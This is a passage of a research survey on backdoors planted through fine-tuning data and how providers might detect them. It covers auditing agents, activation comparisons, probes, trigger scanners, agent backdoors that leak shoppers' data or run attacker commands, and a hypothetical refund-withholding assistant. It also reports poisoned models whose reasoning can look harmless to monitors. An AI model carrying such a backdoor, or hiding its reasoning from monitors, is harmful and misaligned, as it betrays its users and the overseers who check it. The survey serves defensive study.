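| The same, with requests adapted to the data | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Use every tool | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Reading the data alone worked much better than questioning the models alone, which caught almost nothing because the agent could not tell what to ask. Adapting the harmful requests to the training file raised detection from 35.6% to 47.7% at a 1% false positive rate, but made no meaningful difference at 5%.

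With access to every tool and at a 1% false positive rate, the agent caught each kind of attack at least some of the time. It gave some of its highest average scores to the job with the trigger, and Egler and colleagues suspect this is because Sonnet 4's training data included material about "sleeper agents". The lists of numbers were the hardest to catch, since they contain no hint of misalignment. Batch reading exposed the file that was 1% malicious.

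### The combined auditor

A single audit can go wrong if the agent fixates on one odd example. Egler and colleagues therefore had ten agents audit a job separately and gave their reports to an eleventh, which investigated further and set the final score. These agents could only read the data and question the models. The combined auditor caught 49.4% of malicious jobs with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools.

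A single audit with those two tools took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average training job in the study cost $120. Ten audits and a final review would cost a little over $10, about a tenth of the price of an average job. For a customer who trains a small model on 50 examples, the audit could cost more than the training.

### How reliable the figures are

A 1% false positive rate on 100 benign audits means one false alarm. With every tool available, allowing that false alarm raised the number of malicious audits caught from 10 to 90 out of 160. The headline detection rate of 56.2% therefore depends heavily on the score of one benign audit.

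One false alarm in 100 independent audits would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03% to 5.4% for the true rate. But the audits weren't really independent, because they covered only five benign jobs, 20 times each. Egler and colleagues also chose the threshold, a score of 9, on the same audits they used to measure performance. The same threshold could give quite different rates on new jobs.

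The five benign jobs may also be harder to recognize as benign than typical ones. Kashmiri text and deliberately flawed code are unusual training data, and a firm that trains a model to sort support tickets should look less suspicious.

Some of the false alarms were wrong about the customer's intentions but right that the model had a problem. The Kashmiri model occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not much use. Training on general instructions or on the teaching version of the insecure code can also make a model less safe.

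Other false alarms were mistakes. The agent gave the job on proteins and disease high scores because it wrongly thought the data contained false medical information. Such mistakes matter for detecting attacks on users, where the harm may be wrong medical advice. An auditor who can't tell correct facts from false ones will accuse honest customers and may miss dishonest ones.

The study provides less evidence about attacks on users than about misuse. The agent is instructed to check whether the tuned model gives harmful answers to innocent requests, but Egler and colleagues sent the model harmful requests to confirm that each attack worked. None of the eight jobs trained a model to slant product advice or spread false claims about a company. Egler and colleagues also expect that the agent may miss triggers based on meaning, such as a topic, which are the ones ordinary users would set off.

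### When attackers are rare

Most fine-tuning customers are presumably honest, and this makes even a low false positive rate expensive. If a share π of jobs is malicious, and an audit has detection rate d and false positive rate f, the share of flagged jobs that are really malicious is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Suppose one job in 1,000 is malicious and a provider audits 100,000 jobs. At the detection and false-positive rates for the full set of tools, it would catch about 56 of the 100 malicious jobs and wrongly flag 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only about 5% of the flags would be correct.

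That figure depends on the false positive rate, which is uncertain. At 5.4%, about 1% of the flags would be correct, and at 0.03%, about 65% would be. The combined auditor's result of no false positives doesn't resolve this uncertainty, since 100 independent audits without a false alarm would still be compatible with a true rate of 3%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a provider would need about 3,000 audits of different honest jobs without a false alarm. A provider with many customers could run that test, but would first have to establish which jobs were honest.

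The flags could still help human reviewers, who would find an attacker in about one flagged job in 19, compared with one in 1,000 jobs picked at random. Reviewing all 1,055 flagged jobs at half an hour each would take about 530 hours. Reviewers would also have to read many honest customers' private files, which some providers have promised not to do.

A flag is a poor reason to penalise an account. If the provider banned every flagged customer, it would ban about 18 honest ones for each attacker. Repeated flags wouldn't add much evidence, because a company that keeps training on the same unusual but legitimate data will probably keep getting flagged. It would be fairer to withhold the tuned model until someone has reviewed the job, and to penalise the customer only if the review finds an attack.

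But a provider can't let customers resubmit flagged jobs freely. If each attempt had an independent 56.2% chance of being caught, the chance that at least one of three got through would be

1 − 0.562³ ≈ 82%.

The real chance of detection depends on the attack, since the agent catches some kinds much more often than others. A provider could require a review before flagged customers resubmit, which would delay honest customers but prevent attackers from retrying without review.

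### Newer auditors and use by providers

Stronger models may make better auditors. Given only the data and the two models, Sonnet 4 caught 20.3% of malicious jobs at a 1% false positive rate and OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6%. The open model Qwen 2.5 72B rarely accused honest customers, but it also failed to draw out the harmful behaviour. However, Egler and colleagues chose Sonnet 4 over the larger Claude Opus 4 because Opus 4's safeguards made it refuse to work with coded text or material on weapons of mass destruction.

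*Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains an add-on that makes a tuned model report what it has learned. The study tested it on nine models that answered harmful requests in coded text and otherwise behaved normally. Software condensed each model's reports into a list of the five most likely hidden behaviours. These lists identified the real behaviour in 57.8% of runs on average, and at least once for seven of the nine models, although the add-on's training had included nothing like coded text. This rate isn't comparable with Egler and colleagues' 56.2%, because it covers only malicious models and doesn't account for false alarms. Merrill and Medley (2026), in *Symmetry Defeats Auditing*, showed that somebody who controls the tuned weights can hide a malicious model from this method, but a fine-tuning customer doesn't control them.

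Egler and colleagues released their code but concluded that auditing agents need more work before providers can rely on them, since attackers would still often get through. In their public descriptions of their checks, OpenAI and Microsoft screen the file and test the model as separate steps. Either company could be using an auditing agent without announcing it.

Egler and colleagues' agent had access only to text. They expect better results from agents that can also examine the models' internals, which a provider can allow because it has the weights and activations.

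### Comparing the model before and after training

Fine-tuning changes a model's activations on almost every prompt, so a provider comparing the original and fine-tuned models has to distinguish changes caused by a hidden behaviour from the ordinary effects of training.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* does this with a third model, called the reference. The method starts from a clean model and trains it to copy the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 harmless prompts. The reference learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour, but the harmless prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so it doesn't learn the hidden one. A prompt x then gets the score

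s(x) = Σ ‖h(reference)(x) − h(suspect)(x)‖,

where h is the activations at one layer and the sum runs over all layers. A high score means that the suspect model processes the prompt in a way that its ordinary behaviour doesn't explain.

For each suspect model, the study scored 518 groups of ten prompts and checked whether the groups related to the hidden behaviour ranked highest. It rated each ranking on a scale where 1 is perfect and a random ordering would get about 0.02 for the ten highest-ranked groups.

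One backdoor attacked users by making a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model respond romantically when they revealed that they were in acute emotional distress. The ranking for this model scored 0.62. A backdoor triggered by an obsessive love of Harry Potter scored 0.74 on the better of two scoring methods. The lowest score among the four backdoors the researchers trained themselves was 0.32, for one that activated only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. The method also worked on backdoored Llama models made by other researchers.

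These results matter here because the triggers are topics and situations, which the auditing agent may miss. But the method produces a ranked list of prompts that somebody has to interpret, and the ranking scores don't measure how often an honest customer's model would look suspicious. The researchers also added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. A provider could take its test prompts from the customer's training file, an advantage the researchers didn't assume.

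Several other methods don't need the training data to look for what fine-tuning has added. *Watch the Weights* (2025) uses the weights of the base and tuned models. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) can use the two models' next-token probabilities, but the auditor has to supply a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons before and after fine-tuning. This comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour in open models with backdoors or emergent misalignment. They also found that fine-tuning reuses neuron functions from pretraining, which fits the idea that bad examples strengthen characters the model already knows.

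Scanning the weights alone can produce many false alarms. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues had an AI agent build a detector for models with a few directly edited neurons. It flagged 91.4% of the edited models and 9.7% of the clean ones. If one model in 1,000 were malicious, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. The detector is also built for the wrong kind of change in this setting, because direct edits change a few neurons a lot, while fine-tuning, the only method open to an API customer, changes the weights broadly.

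### Probes

A provider can also read activations with a probe, as Cao and colleagues did to recognise harmful requests. Anthropic researchers tested probes on backdoored models like those in *Sleeper Agents*, and trained some of the probes on generic pairs of statements unrelated to the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the probes detected, with an AUROC above 99%, when such a model was about to misbehave. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 50%.

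A probe of this kind detects when the backdoor is active, but it doesn't find the trigger. In tests before release, it would react only if the provider's prompts included the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues call the need for such prompts unrealistic in practice. That objection is fair for someone who downloads an unknown model, but a provider can run the prompts in the customer's training file and see which ones set off the probe.

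Probes are also useful after release, when real users supply the triggers. They could catch attacks that text filters miss, if the activations reveal bad intent behind an answer that looks harmless. The published result comes from models that researchers trained to misbehave in known ways, so it doesn't show that a probe would recognise subtly wrong advice. A probe that runs on every conversation also has to be extremely accurate, for the same reason that an auditor looking for rare attackers does.

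### Searching for the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that tries to recover the trigger itself. It first gets the model to repeat pieces of its training data, using 510 different settings for generating text. It then looks for fragments that keep recurring and tests whether each one, placed before an ordinary prompt, affects the model as a trigger would. Each candidate x gets a score, averaged over several prompts:

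L(x) = γ·L(attention) + δ·L(entropy) + ζ·L(divergence).

The attention term measures how much the model draws on the candidate text while it processes the rest of the prompt. It tends to be low for a trigger, which backdoored models process almost separately from the other text. Entropy measures how unpredictable the answer is, and it falls when a trigger forces a fixed response. The divergence term is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts.

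The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and checks whether any sharply changes the model's behaviour. In tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, it found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence and five of six that produced insecure code. In one of those five, the phrase it found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

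When the scanner missed a backdoor, either it hadn't isolated the trigger from the leaked text or the trigger hadn't ranked in the top ten. The first problem should matter less to a provider, which already has the training file and could search it directly. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%.

The last step depends on knowing roughly what to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured repetition for the fixed sentence and security flaws for the code. Detecting a backdoor that recommends one brand of phone would require a third measure, which the provider would have to think of. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence. It notes that the scanner works best when the trigger always leads to the same response, but most attacks on users would produce varied answers.

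A trigger is harder to find when it is a topic instead of a fixed string. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what a model's backdoor did and tried to use the model's internals to identify a trigger based on meaning, such as a particular year. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, trained a few hundred backdoored versions of six open models with 1 to 70 billion weights. They could easily tell that something was odd about these models, but recovering the trigger was hard. Two methods that searched for effective prompts never found the planted trigger, because many unrelated words also made the models comply with harmful requests and the searches kept finding those instead. A third method, which measured how a word affects the weights involved in refusing, recovered the trigger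 42% of the time. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the paper on this benchmark, likewise concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants, because every language model contains countless harmless behaviours that work like backdoors, such as switching to Spanish when asked, and a general search for cues will find those. The argument is strong for a defender who has only the finished model, but a provider also has the base model and can discard any cue that works equally well on it. They also assume that the defender can't see the training data, since an attacker may have deleted the bad examples, but a fine-tuning customer can't delete the copy that the provider trained on.

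### Switching a backdoor off

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues steered models' activations to try to disable backdoors without finding their triggers. They tested 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. A direction taken from Anthropic's probe worked no better than random ones, and no single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the models. A direction can evidently help detect a backdoor without controlling it, which fits the results of *LLM Forensics*.

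Steering worked better when the researchers built the direction from the trigger, but somebody who has downloaded a suspicious model won't know the trigger. They also found that multiple-choice tests can miss damage steering does to a model's written answers, so a repaired model may look less damaged than it is.

A provider has less need for such a repair. If it suspects a backdoor, it can refuse to release the tuned model, and it still has the base model. An honest customer whose data someone has tampered with can remove the bad examples and train again, if the audit has identified them.

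## Who is harmed when a backdoored model runs inside an application

The owner of an application already controls its code and the instructions the model receives before each conversation. An owner who wants to cheat users can write the cheating into either one, change it at any time, and avoid the cost and checks of a fine-tuning job. Such an owner seems to have little reason to hide harmful behaviour in the model instead.

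Many dishonest application owners have no good reason to backdoor their own model. An online shop that wants its assistant to push the products with the highest margins can do that with one line of instructions, or its code can leave the other products out of the list that the assistant sees. But some owners gain something from a backdoor, and some attackers can reach the training data without any control over the application.

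### What a backdoor offers a dishonest owner

A backdoor lets an application's owner cheat users without giving the assistant a written instruction to do so. Such an instruction would be evidence that an employee could leak, a court could order the firm to hand over, or users could sometimes talk the assistant into repeating. If somebody complains about a bad answer from a backdoored model, the owner can call it an ordinary AI mistake and blame the provider.

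This deniability is incomplete because the owner had to upload a training file. Anyone who obtains the file can look for the pattern, and the provider's records show which account submitted the job. But users and most of the firm's staff are much less likely to come across this evidence.

A backdoor may also remove protections that the provider promises to end users. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, for example, lists some things Claude should do regardless of the application owner's instructions, such as referring users to emergency services when a life is at risk. Since fine-tuning can weaken refusals, it may weaken these protections too, though Qi and colleagues didn't test that. An owner whose instructions the model refuses to follow could also switch to an open model.

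### Insiders, suppliers and outsiders

The case for hiding something in the model is much stronger when the attacker doesn't own the application.

| Attacker | Control over code and instructions | Control over training data | What a backdoor adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest owner | Full | Full | Deniability, and perhaps fewer protections for users |
| Employee or contractor who prepares the data | None | Most or all of the file | Possibly the only way to change the application's behaviour |
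| Company that sells training data | None | The examples it supplies | The same, with several clients at once |
| Outsider whose text or ratings enter the data | None | Indirect | An effect that lasts after the text is gone |

The people who write training examples often don't deploy software. Many firms require a second engineer to approve a change to the code, but a file of 5,000 sample conversations probably gets less attention. An employee with a grudge, or a contractor paid by a competitor, could add examples that plant a backdoor, which would keep working after that person left. If the firm later fine-tuned the same model further, as OpenAI's service allows, the backdoor could carry over to the new version.

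A data supplier has a similar opportunity. Souly and colleagues found that a small, nearly constant number of poisoned examples is enough to plant a backdoor, which makes this opportunity easier to use. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, notes that signatures, dataset datasheets and similar records make a supply chain more transparent but don't establish that a model behaves safely. A signature can prove that a file came from the supplier unchanged, but it will still be valid if the supplier added the poisoned examples.

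Someone with no access to the training file may also be able to influence it. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes attackers who coax a model into subtly biased answers and then give them a thumbs up, so that a developer who trains on user ratings reinforces the bias. The warning concerns AI laboratories, but a shop that fine-tunes its assistant on its best-rated support chats would have the same weakness.

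All these routes use fine-tuning data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues (2026) instead poisoned a model's pretraining data to plant a backdoor that runs commands. Neither a fine-tuning customer nor the customer's suppliers can do this through an API.

### Experiments with support and web agents

Backdoors can do more damage in agents, AI systems that use tools to do things like look up an order or run a command. A backdoored agent can cause harm through these actions even if nobody reads its output, whereas a backdoored chatbot can only mislead the person who reads its answer.

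*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) studied agents built on small and medium-sized open models. Some handled simulated customer service for a retailer, with tools to look up customers' details and change orders. Others browsed websites. When a backdoored agent read a certain harmless-looking passage, it sent private information to the attacker's server and then carried on with its task.

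The researchers first put poisoned examples directly into the training data, as a dishonest supplier might. With 100 poisoned examples and 4,000 clean ones, a support agent with 7 billion weights leaked data in 97% of triggered tests. With 80 it leaked in about 1%, and with 40 it never leaked. Attacking a web agent took more poisoned examples, but they made up a smaller share of its data. It leaked in 99% of tests when 454 examples, or 1% of the data, were poisoned. Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned examples, support agents with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights all leaked almost every time, while one with 3 billion leaked about half the time.

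In another experiment, the attacker poisoned the training data without editing the dataset directly. Companies often have a stronger "teacher" model carry out tasks and then train a cheaper model on the records. The researchers planted hostile instructions in the web pages and tool results that the teacher would read. The teacher sometimes followed them, and its bad actions became training examples. After training, the support agent followed the same instructions in every test, up from 17% before training, and the web agent followed them in 92% of tests, up from 41%.

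Boisvert and colleagues also trained backdoored agents further on clean data. After as many as 5,000 clean examples, the support agents still leaked in more than 90% of triggered tests, and the web agents leaked in all of them. The provider supplies the base model in a closed service, so this result mainly concerns firms that keep training their own earlier models.

Training on the poisoned data improved the agents' performance. One support agent completed 44% of its tasks after this training, up from 23% before. Clean data would have helped about as much, so the poison neither caused nor reduced the improvement. A manager who checked only whether the agent had improved would have deployed it.

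### What the defences caught

The table shows results for the defences that Boisvert and colleagues tested. Each cell gives the share of malicious cases that a defence flagged, followed by the share of harmless cases it flagged by mistake.

| Defence | Support agent | Web agent |
|---|---|---|
| AprielGuard, screening the data | 4.3% / 6.3% | 3.2% / 0.6% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard, screening the data | 7.8% / 51.8% | 7.5% / 9.3% |
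| *Watch the Weights*, checking the model | 100% / 97% | 100% / 100% |
| GPT-5 nano, judging each action | 87.5% / 59.3% | 89.1% / 0% |
| GPT-5 mini, judging each action | 0% / 89.2% | 100% / 0% |
| GPT-5, judging each action | 23.1% / 34.3% | 29.1% / 0% |

The data screeners in the first two rows are general safety classifiers. Two others flagged about 1% of the malicious examples or fewer. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the harmless support data because it reacts to addresses and card numbers, which are common in customer service conversations. *Watch the Weights* looks for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights. It caught every malicious case but also flagged nearly everything else, because the researchers set its baseline for normal activity using examples of somewhat different tasks. A provider might be able to calibrate it better with the customer's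 own data.

The AI judges did well on web tasks, where an agent rarely needs to send a user's goals to an unknown server. They couldn't tell a leak from ordinary work in customer service, where tools routinely handle personal details. The largest judge also did worse than the smaller ones on the web tasks, so a provider can't assume that a stronger model will be a better judge. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

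AprielGuard's one clear success was flagging 69% of the web examples that came from the fooled teacher, with no false alarms. More than 370 of the 1,242 bad examples would still have got through. The web agent started to show the backdoor at 225 bad examples, though it rarely acted on it at that number, so the screening could have weakened the attack without stopping it.

An auditing agent like the one Egler and colleagues built, which was not among these defences, might do better because the leaks depend on text that appears in the training file.

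### Coding agents

A coding agent often runs commands with all the permissions of the programmer who uses it. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, that poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker's commands run on someone else's computer.

Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), three of whom also co-wrote the post, measured attacks of this kind in *Kerkoporta*. They planted backdoors in two open Qwen models, with 4 and 9 billion weights. The trigger was text that the agent came across while working, for instance in a project file. Depending on the version, the agent then deleted the user's working folder, installed a program that reported every later command to the attacker, or opened a connection that let the attacker control the machine.

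With one poisoned example for every two clean ones, the attacks succeeded in 84% to 95% of tests on software projects that the models hadn't seen in training. With one for every four, they succeeded in 33% to 63%. The researchers tested one version of the attack at ratios of one to ten or lower, and it never worked on unfamiliar projects. The highest ratio required about 1,200 poisoned examples, compared with the 100 that Boisvert and colleagues needed. An employee who prepares the whole training file could add that many, but a supplier who slips in a few dozen examples could not have carried out this attack.

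Without the trigger, the harmful actions never occurred in 11 of the 12 main combinations of model, attack and dose, and occurred in 5% of tests in the other. The backdoors also worked in agent software that the researchers hadn't used for training, although less often. The larger model's success rate was 91% in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and 63% in OpenAI's Codex.

Syros and colleagues also restricted a backdoor to one group of users by making it depend on both the trigger text and a tool that only Claude Code offers. With both present, the attack worked 63% of the time in the smaller model and 95% in the larger. It never worked with the trigger alone, so a tester who runs the model in other software, or without that tool, would see nothing wrong.

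The poisoned training made both models somewhat worse at ordinary coding. The researchers reversed most of this decline with reinforcement learning on normal tasks, but the backdoor's success rate stayed almost unchanged. The reinforcement learning rewarded completed tasks and didn't punish the harmful action, so a developer who trained specifically against the backdoor might have weakened it more.

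In the study's successful versions, the model mentioned the trigger in its written reasoning before acting. Versions that didn't do this succeeded in at most 1% of tests on unfamiliar projects. Although the study tested no detector, a provider that monitors its models' reasoning would have a good chance of catching such a backdoor. Monitoring may not keep working, because Syros and colleagues cite other work in which poisoned models produced reasoning that looked harmless.

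Both studies used open models that the researchers trained themselves. The results show what a backdoored agent can do, but not which attacks would get past a closed service's checks, because no provider screened the training data or tested the tuned model. Syros and colleagues also assume that the attacker publishes the finished model for anyone to download, which a customer fine-tuning a closed model can't do.

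### End users

A shopper who asks a backdoored support agent to change an order could lose control of their personal data. One sample conversation from Boisvert and colleagues ends with the agent confirming an exchange of jigsaw puzzles and a refund of $7.98, without mentioning that it has also sent a shopper's name, address and payment methods to another server.

The shopper can't notice this, but the application's owner could by checking which tools the agent called and where it sent data. The owner can also prevent it by not giving the agent any tool that sends data to arbitrary addresses, since a backdoor can't use permissions the agent doesn't have. The provider sees the tool call in the model's output but may not know which addresses belong to the customer.

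Agents also make it easier for an attacker to choose victims. With a chatbot, the user has to type the trigger or the application has to supply it. An agent also reads web pages, files and emails, so the attacker can put the trigger in any of these, and the user doesn't have to do anything unusual to set it off.

Because the tuned model is private to one account, the number of victims depends on that customer's applications. If an application has N conversations a day, a share t of them contain the trigger, and the backdoor then works with probability s, it harms about

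N · t · s

users a day. With 5,000 conversations, a trigger in 1% of them and a success rate of 97%, that is about 49 people a day, or nearly 1,500 a month.

### People affected by users' decisions

Some victims never use the application. If a programmer ships insecure code from a tuned model, a thief can later exploit the flaw to steal customers' data. A job applicant could lose an interview because a recruiter's AI assistant wrote an unfair summary of their application.

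Microsoft describes a hypothetical finance chief who asks an assistant to compare cloud suppliers. The assistant strongly recommends one, and the company commits millions to a contract. Weeks earlier, the executive had clicked a web button that planted a bias toward that supplier in the assistant's memory. A model with a backdoor triggered by the mention of cloud suppliers could give the same advice, and the company's staff and shareholders would share the loss.

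People affected by what a user does with the model's answer are unlikely to notice a problem, because they don't see the answer and may not know that anyone used a model. They depend on the user to check it. A code review or a second opinion on a contract could catch the problem, but people often use AI to avoid that kind of work.

Keeping the tuned model private does little to limit this harm. Only a team of 20 programmers may use the model, but if they ship a product to 100,000 customers with the same security hole in every copy, all of those customers are exposed.

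### The deceived customer

A firm whose employee or supplier has tampered with its training data is also a victim. Boisvert, Puri and Drouin's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes a hypothetical product manager who gives an agent confidential sales forecasts and asks it to draft a strategy memo. During its research, the agent reads a blog post containing the trigger, which causes it to send the forecasts to an attacker. The manager receives a good memo and suspects nothing.

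The damage can be worse if the application relies on the model for security. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, showed that a model can seem to improve after fine-tuning on a small dataset and still carry a significant bias. If such a model sorted a company's security alerts, a bias towards dismissing some of them could let an intruder stay in the network.

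The customer has some means of finding the backdoor. It has the training file, knows its own business, and can ask the base model and the tuned one the same questions. But as AI News points out, Microsoft's backdoor scanner needs access to the weights, so a company that uses a closed model through an API can't run it. The provider could run the scanner for the customer.

The customer may still be harmed if the provider finds the backdoor. An audit of the training file and the model can show that a job is malicious, but not who made it so. By closing the account, the provider will sometimes punish the victim and leave the data supplier free to sell the same data to others.

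A supplier with 20 clients could get the same poisoned examples into 20 private tuned models. Only the provider could notice the same suspicious examples arriving from different accounts. It could compare digital fingerprints of the examples without having staff read them, but this would catch only exact copies, and a supplier could easily reword each set.

### The provider

A backdoor in a fine-tuned model leaves the provider's base model intact, so the provider's losses are mostly indirect. The provider has to investigate, it may lose customers who no longer trust the service, and news reports may name its model instead of the small firm that tuned it.

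The provider is also best able to find an attack, but it does not know the customer's business, and some of the subtlest attacks are visible only to someone who does.

### A support assistant that withholds refunds

Suppose a broadband company hires a contractor to prepare training data for its support assistant and pays the contractor a bonus if refund costs fall. Company policy entitles every customer to a $10 refund after an outage. In the contractor's examples, the assistant offers the refund to customers on yearly contracts but usually doesn't offer it to those on prepaid plans. The application gives the model each customer's plan, so the plan can serve as the trigger.

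Nobody seems to have tested exactly this backdoor, but a model could plausibly learn it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a model that answers questions normally but, when the trigger is present, adds a fact about whales after its first sentence. Teaching a model to leave something out may be harder or easier than teaching it to add something. The Claude Code experiment shows that a backdoor can depend on details of the setting that the user never typed.

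Data screening would almost certainly miss the problem, because no example contains violence, hate or anything else on the providers' published lists. Advice to restart a router is sound, and a reviewer who read the prepaid examples one at a time would see polite, correct answers.

Sorting the whole file by plan would work better. The reviewer would find many similar complaints about outages, with refunds in most of the answers to contract customers and in few of the answers to prepaid ones. But many companies do give prepaid customers fewer benefits, so the provider would have to ask someone at the broadband company, other than the contractor, whether this was its policy.

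The tuned model would then pass the safety tests, since it still refuses what it should and writes nothing offensive. An auditing agent could catch the difference by asking about the same outage twice and changing only the plan. Say the model offers a refund to 90% of contract customers and 30% of prepaid ones. If the agent asked n questions in both versions, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much chance would move it, would be about

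√((0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7) / n).

With 50 questions this is 0.08, so a difference of 0.6 is very unlikely to be chance. The test is easy to run, but the agent has to think of it. It might do so if it reads the training file first. Even then, the agent might give the job a low risk score, because an unequal refund policy looks like a business decision.

Filters on the live conversations would see nothing. Nor would most customers, since a prepaid customer doesn't know what the assistant tells other people.

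The broadband company has the best chance of noticing the problem, through its own accounts. Suppose it handles 10,000 outage complaints a month, 1,000 of them from prepaid customers. If the share of prepaid complaints that get a refund offer drops from 90% to 30%, the overall share falls only from 90% to 84%, which a manager could put down to many causes. The gap is obvious once someone splits the figures by plan. Until then, about 600 customers a month miss out on refunds totaling $6,000.

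If the company's owner had ordered the cheating, nobody at the company would have a reason to split the figures. The owner could also have cheated more simply by adding a rule to the application's code.

### Real attacks on users of agents

The backdoored models in this section come from researchers' experiments. Criminals have attacked users of AI agents in 2026, but in the following two cases they tampered with the software around the model.

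In June, someone with access to a contributor's account added malicious files to one of Microsoft's public GitHub repositories, according to StepSecurity. When a programmer opened the project in an AI coding tool or code editor, the files ran the attacker's code on the programmer's computer. Hours later, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reported another attack in November. Two releases of a Microsoft package for building agents contained a program that stole login credentials for cloud and coding services.

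Neither attack involved a tuned model, and it is unclear whether anyone has harmed users through a customer's tuned version of a closed model. Both cases suggest that an attacker might not bother to tune one, because hostile code runs reliably, needs no training, and can reach every programmer who installs the package or opens the project.

A lack of well-known cases would be weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. The broadband company's customers would never learn they had missed a refund, and a company that discovered a backdoor in its assistant might replace the model and say nothing.

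### Who answers in law

The European Union's AI Act gives different duties to the developer of a general-purpose model, such as GPT-4.1, and to the firm that builds an application on it. A firm that modifies a model can become the provider of a new one and take on some of a developer's duties. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission says this generally happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

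Fine-tuning customers come nowhere near that. The computing power for training is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, and the number of weights is the same before and after. If the base model trained on 10 trillion tokens and the customer's file has 100,000 examples of 500 tokens each, one pass through the file uses about

50 million / 10 trillion = 0.0005%

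as much. The rule looks only at computing power, so it makes no difference how much harm the examples do.

The developer therefore keeps its duties for the base model, and the customer is responsible for the application. The customer's duties are heaviest in areas the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit. Once the high-risk rules apply, providers of these systems must take appropriate measures against data poisoning and other attacks. A broadband company's support assistant would not normally be high-risk. The Act also bans AI systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause significant harm. A dishonest owner could break that rule, but a missed $10 refund probably wouldn't count as significant harm.

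An employee or data supplier who plants a backdoor doesn't have a provider's duties under the Act merely for preparing the data, so the customer would have to rely on criminal law or its contract with that person. The Act doesn't give victims a right to compensation. Users would have to claim under other laws, most likely against the company whose application they used, and that company could try to recover the money from whoever tampered with the data. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They cover injuries and damaged property, but not purely financial losses like the broadband customers' refunds.

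## Who still has this access, and what published methods add

OpenAI ran the fine-tuning service that most of the experiments on closed models used, and is closing it in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it cut off organisations that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027.

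OpenAI promised to keep customers' tuned models running until it retires the base model. In October it announced that it will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both on 14 January 2027. A model tuned on the last day OpenAI allows training will therefore run for about eight days, unless the customer can arrange dedicated capacity, which OpenAI says is possible in some cases.

### What customers can still tune

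For ordinary text, OpenAI's remaining customers can tune only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. In October, OpenAI shut down GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest version, and o4-mini, the only model it had offered for reinforcement fine-tuning.

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, while the developer guides listed beside OpenAI's *Changelog* now cover GPT-6.2. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model. According to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), Luna costs less per token than any of the four models it replaces.

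Microsoft is keeping the same OpenAI models available for longer. The table shows its dates as they stood in June 2026, alongside OpenAI's.

| Service and model | Who can start a job | Training ends | Tuned models stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Customers active in mid-2026 | 6 January 2027 | 14 January 2027 |
| Microsoft: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Existing customers | April 2027 or later | 1 October 2027 |
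| Microsoft: GPT-4.1, mini and nano | Existing customers | April 2027 or later | 14 October 2027 |
| Microsoft: o4-mini | Existing customers | April 2027 or later | 16 October 2027 |

Under Microsoft's schedule, new customers could no longer fine-tune these models once the base models retired in October 2026. The main exception is GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026, Microsoft moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 to "gated GA", which seems to mean a full release limited to approved customers.

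Microsoft's other terms are ordinary commercial ones. A customer needs an Azure cloud subscription and a project there, but Microsoft's listed requirements don't include stating what the tuned model is for. Microsoft charges by the hour to host a tuned model, even if nobody uses it, and removes it from service after 15 days without a request, although the customer can redeploy it. Some of a customer's employees can be allowed to train models but not deploy them. An employee with a grudge might therefore need a colleague's help to release a backdoored model, but the colleague may approve it without looking at the training file.

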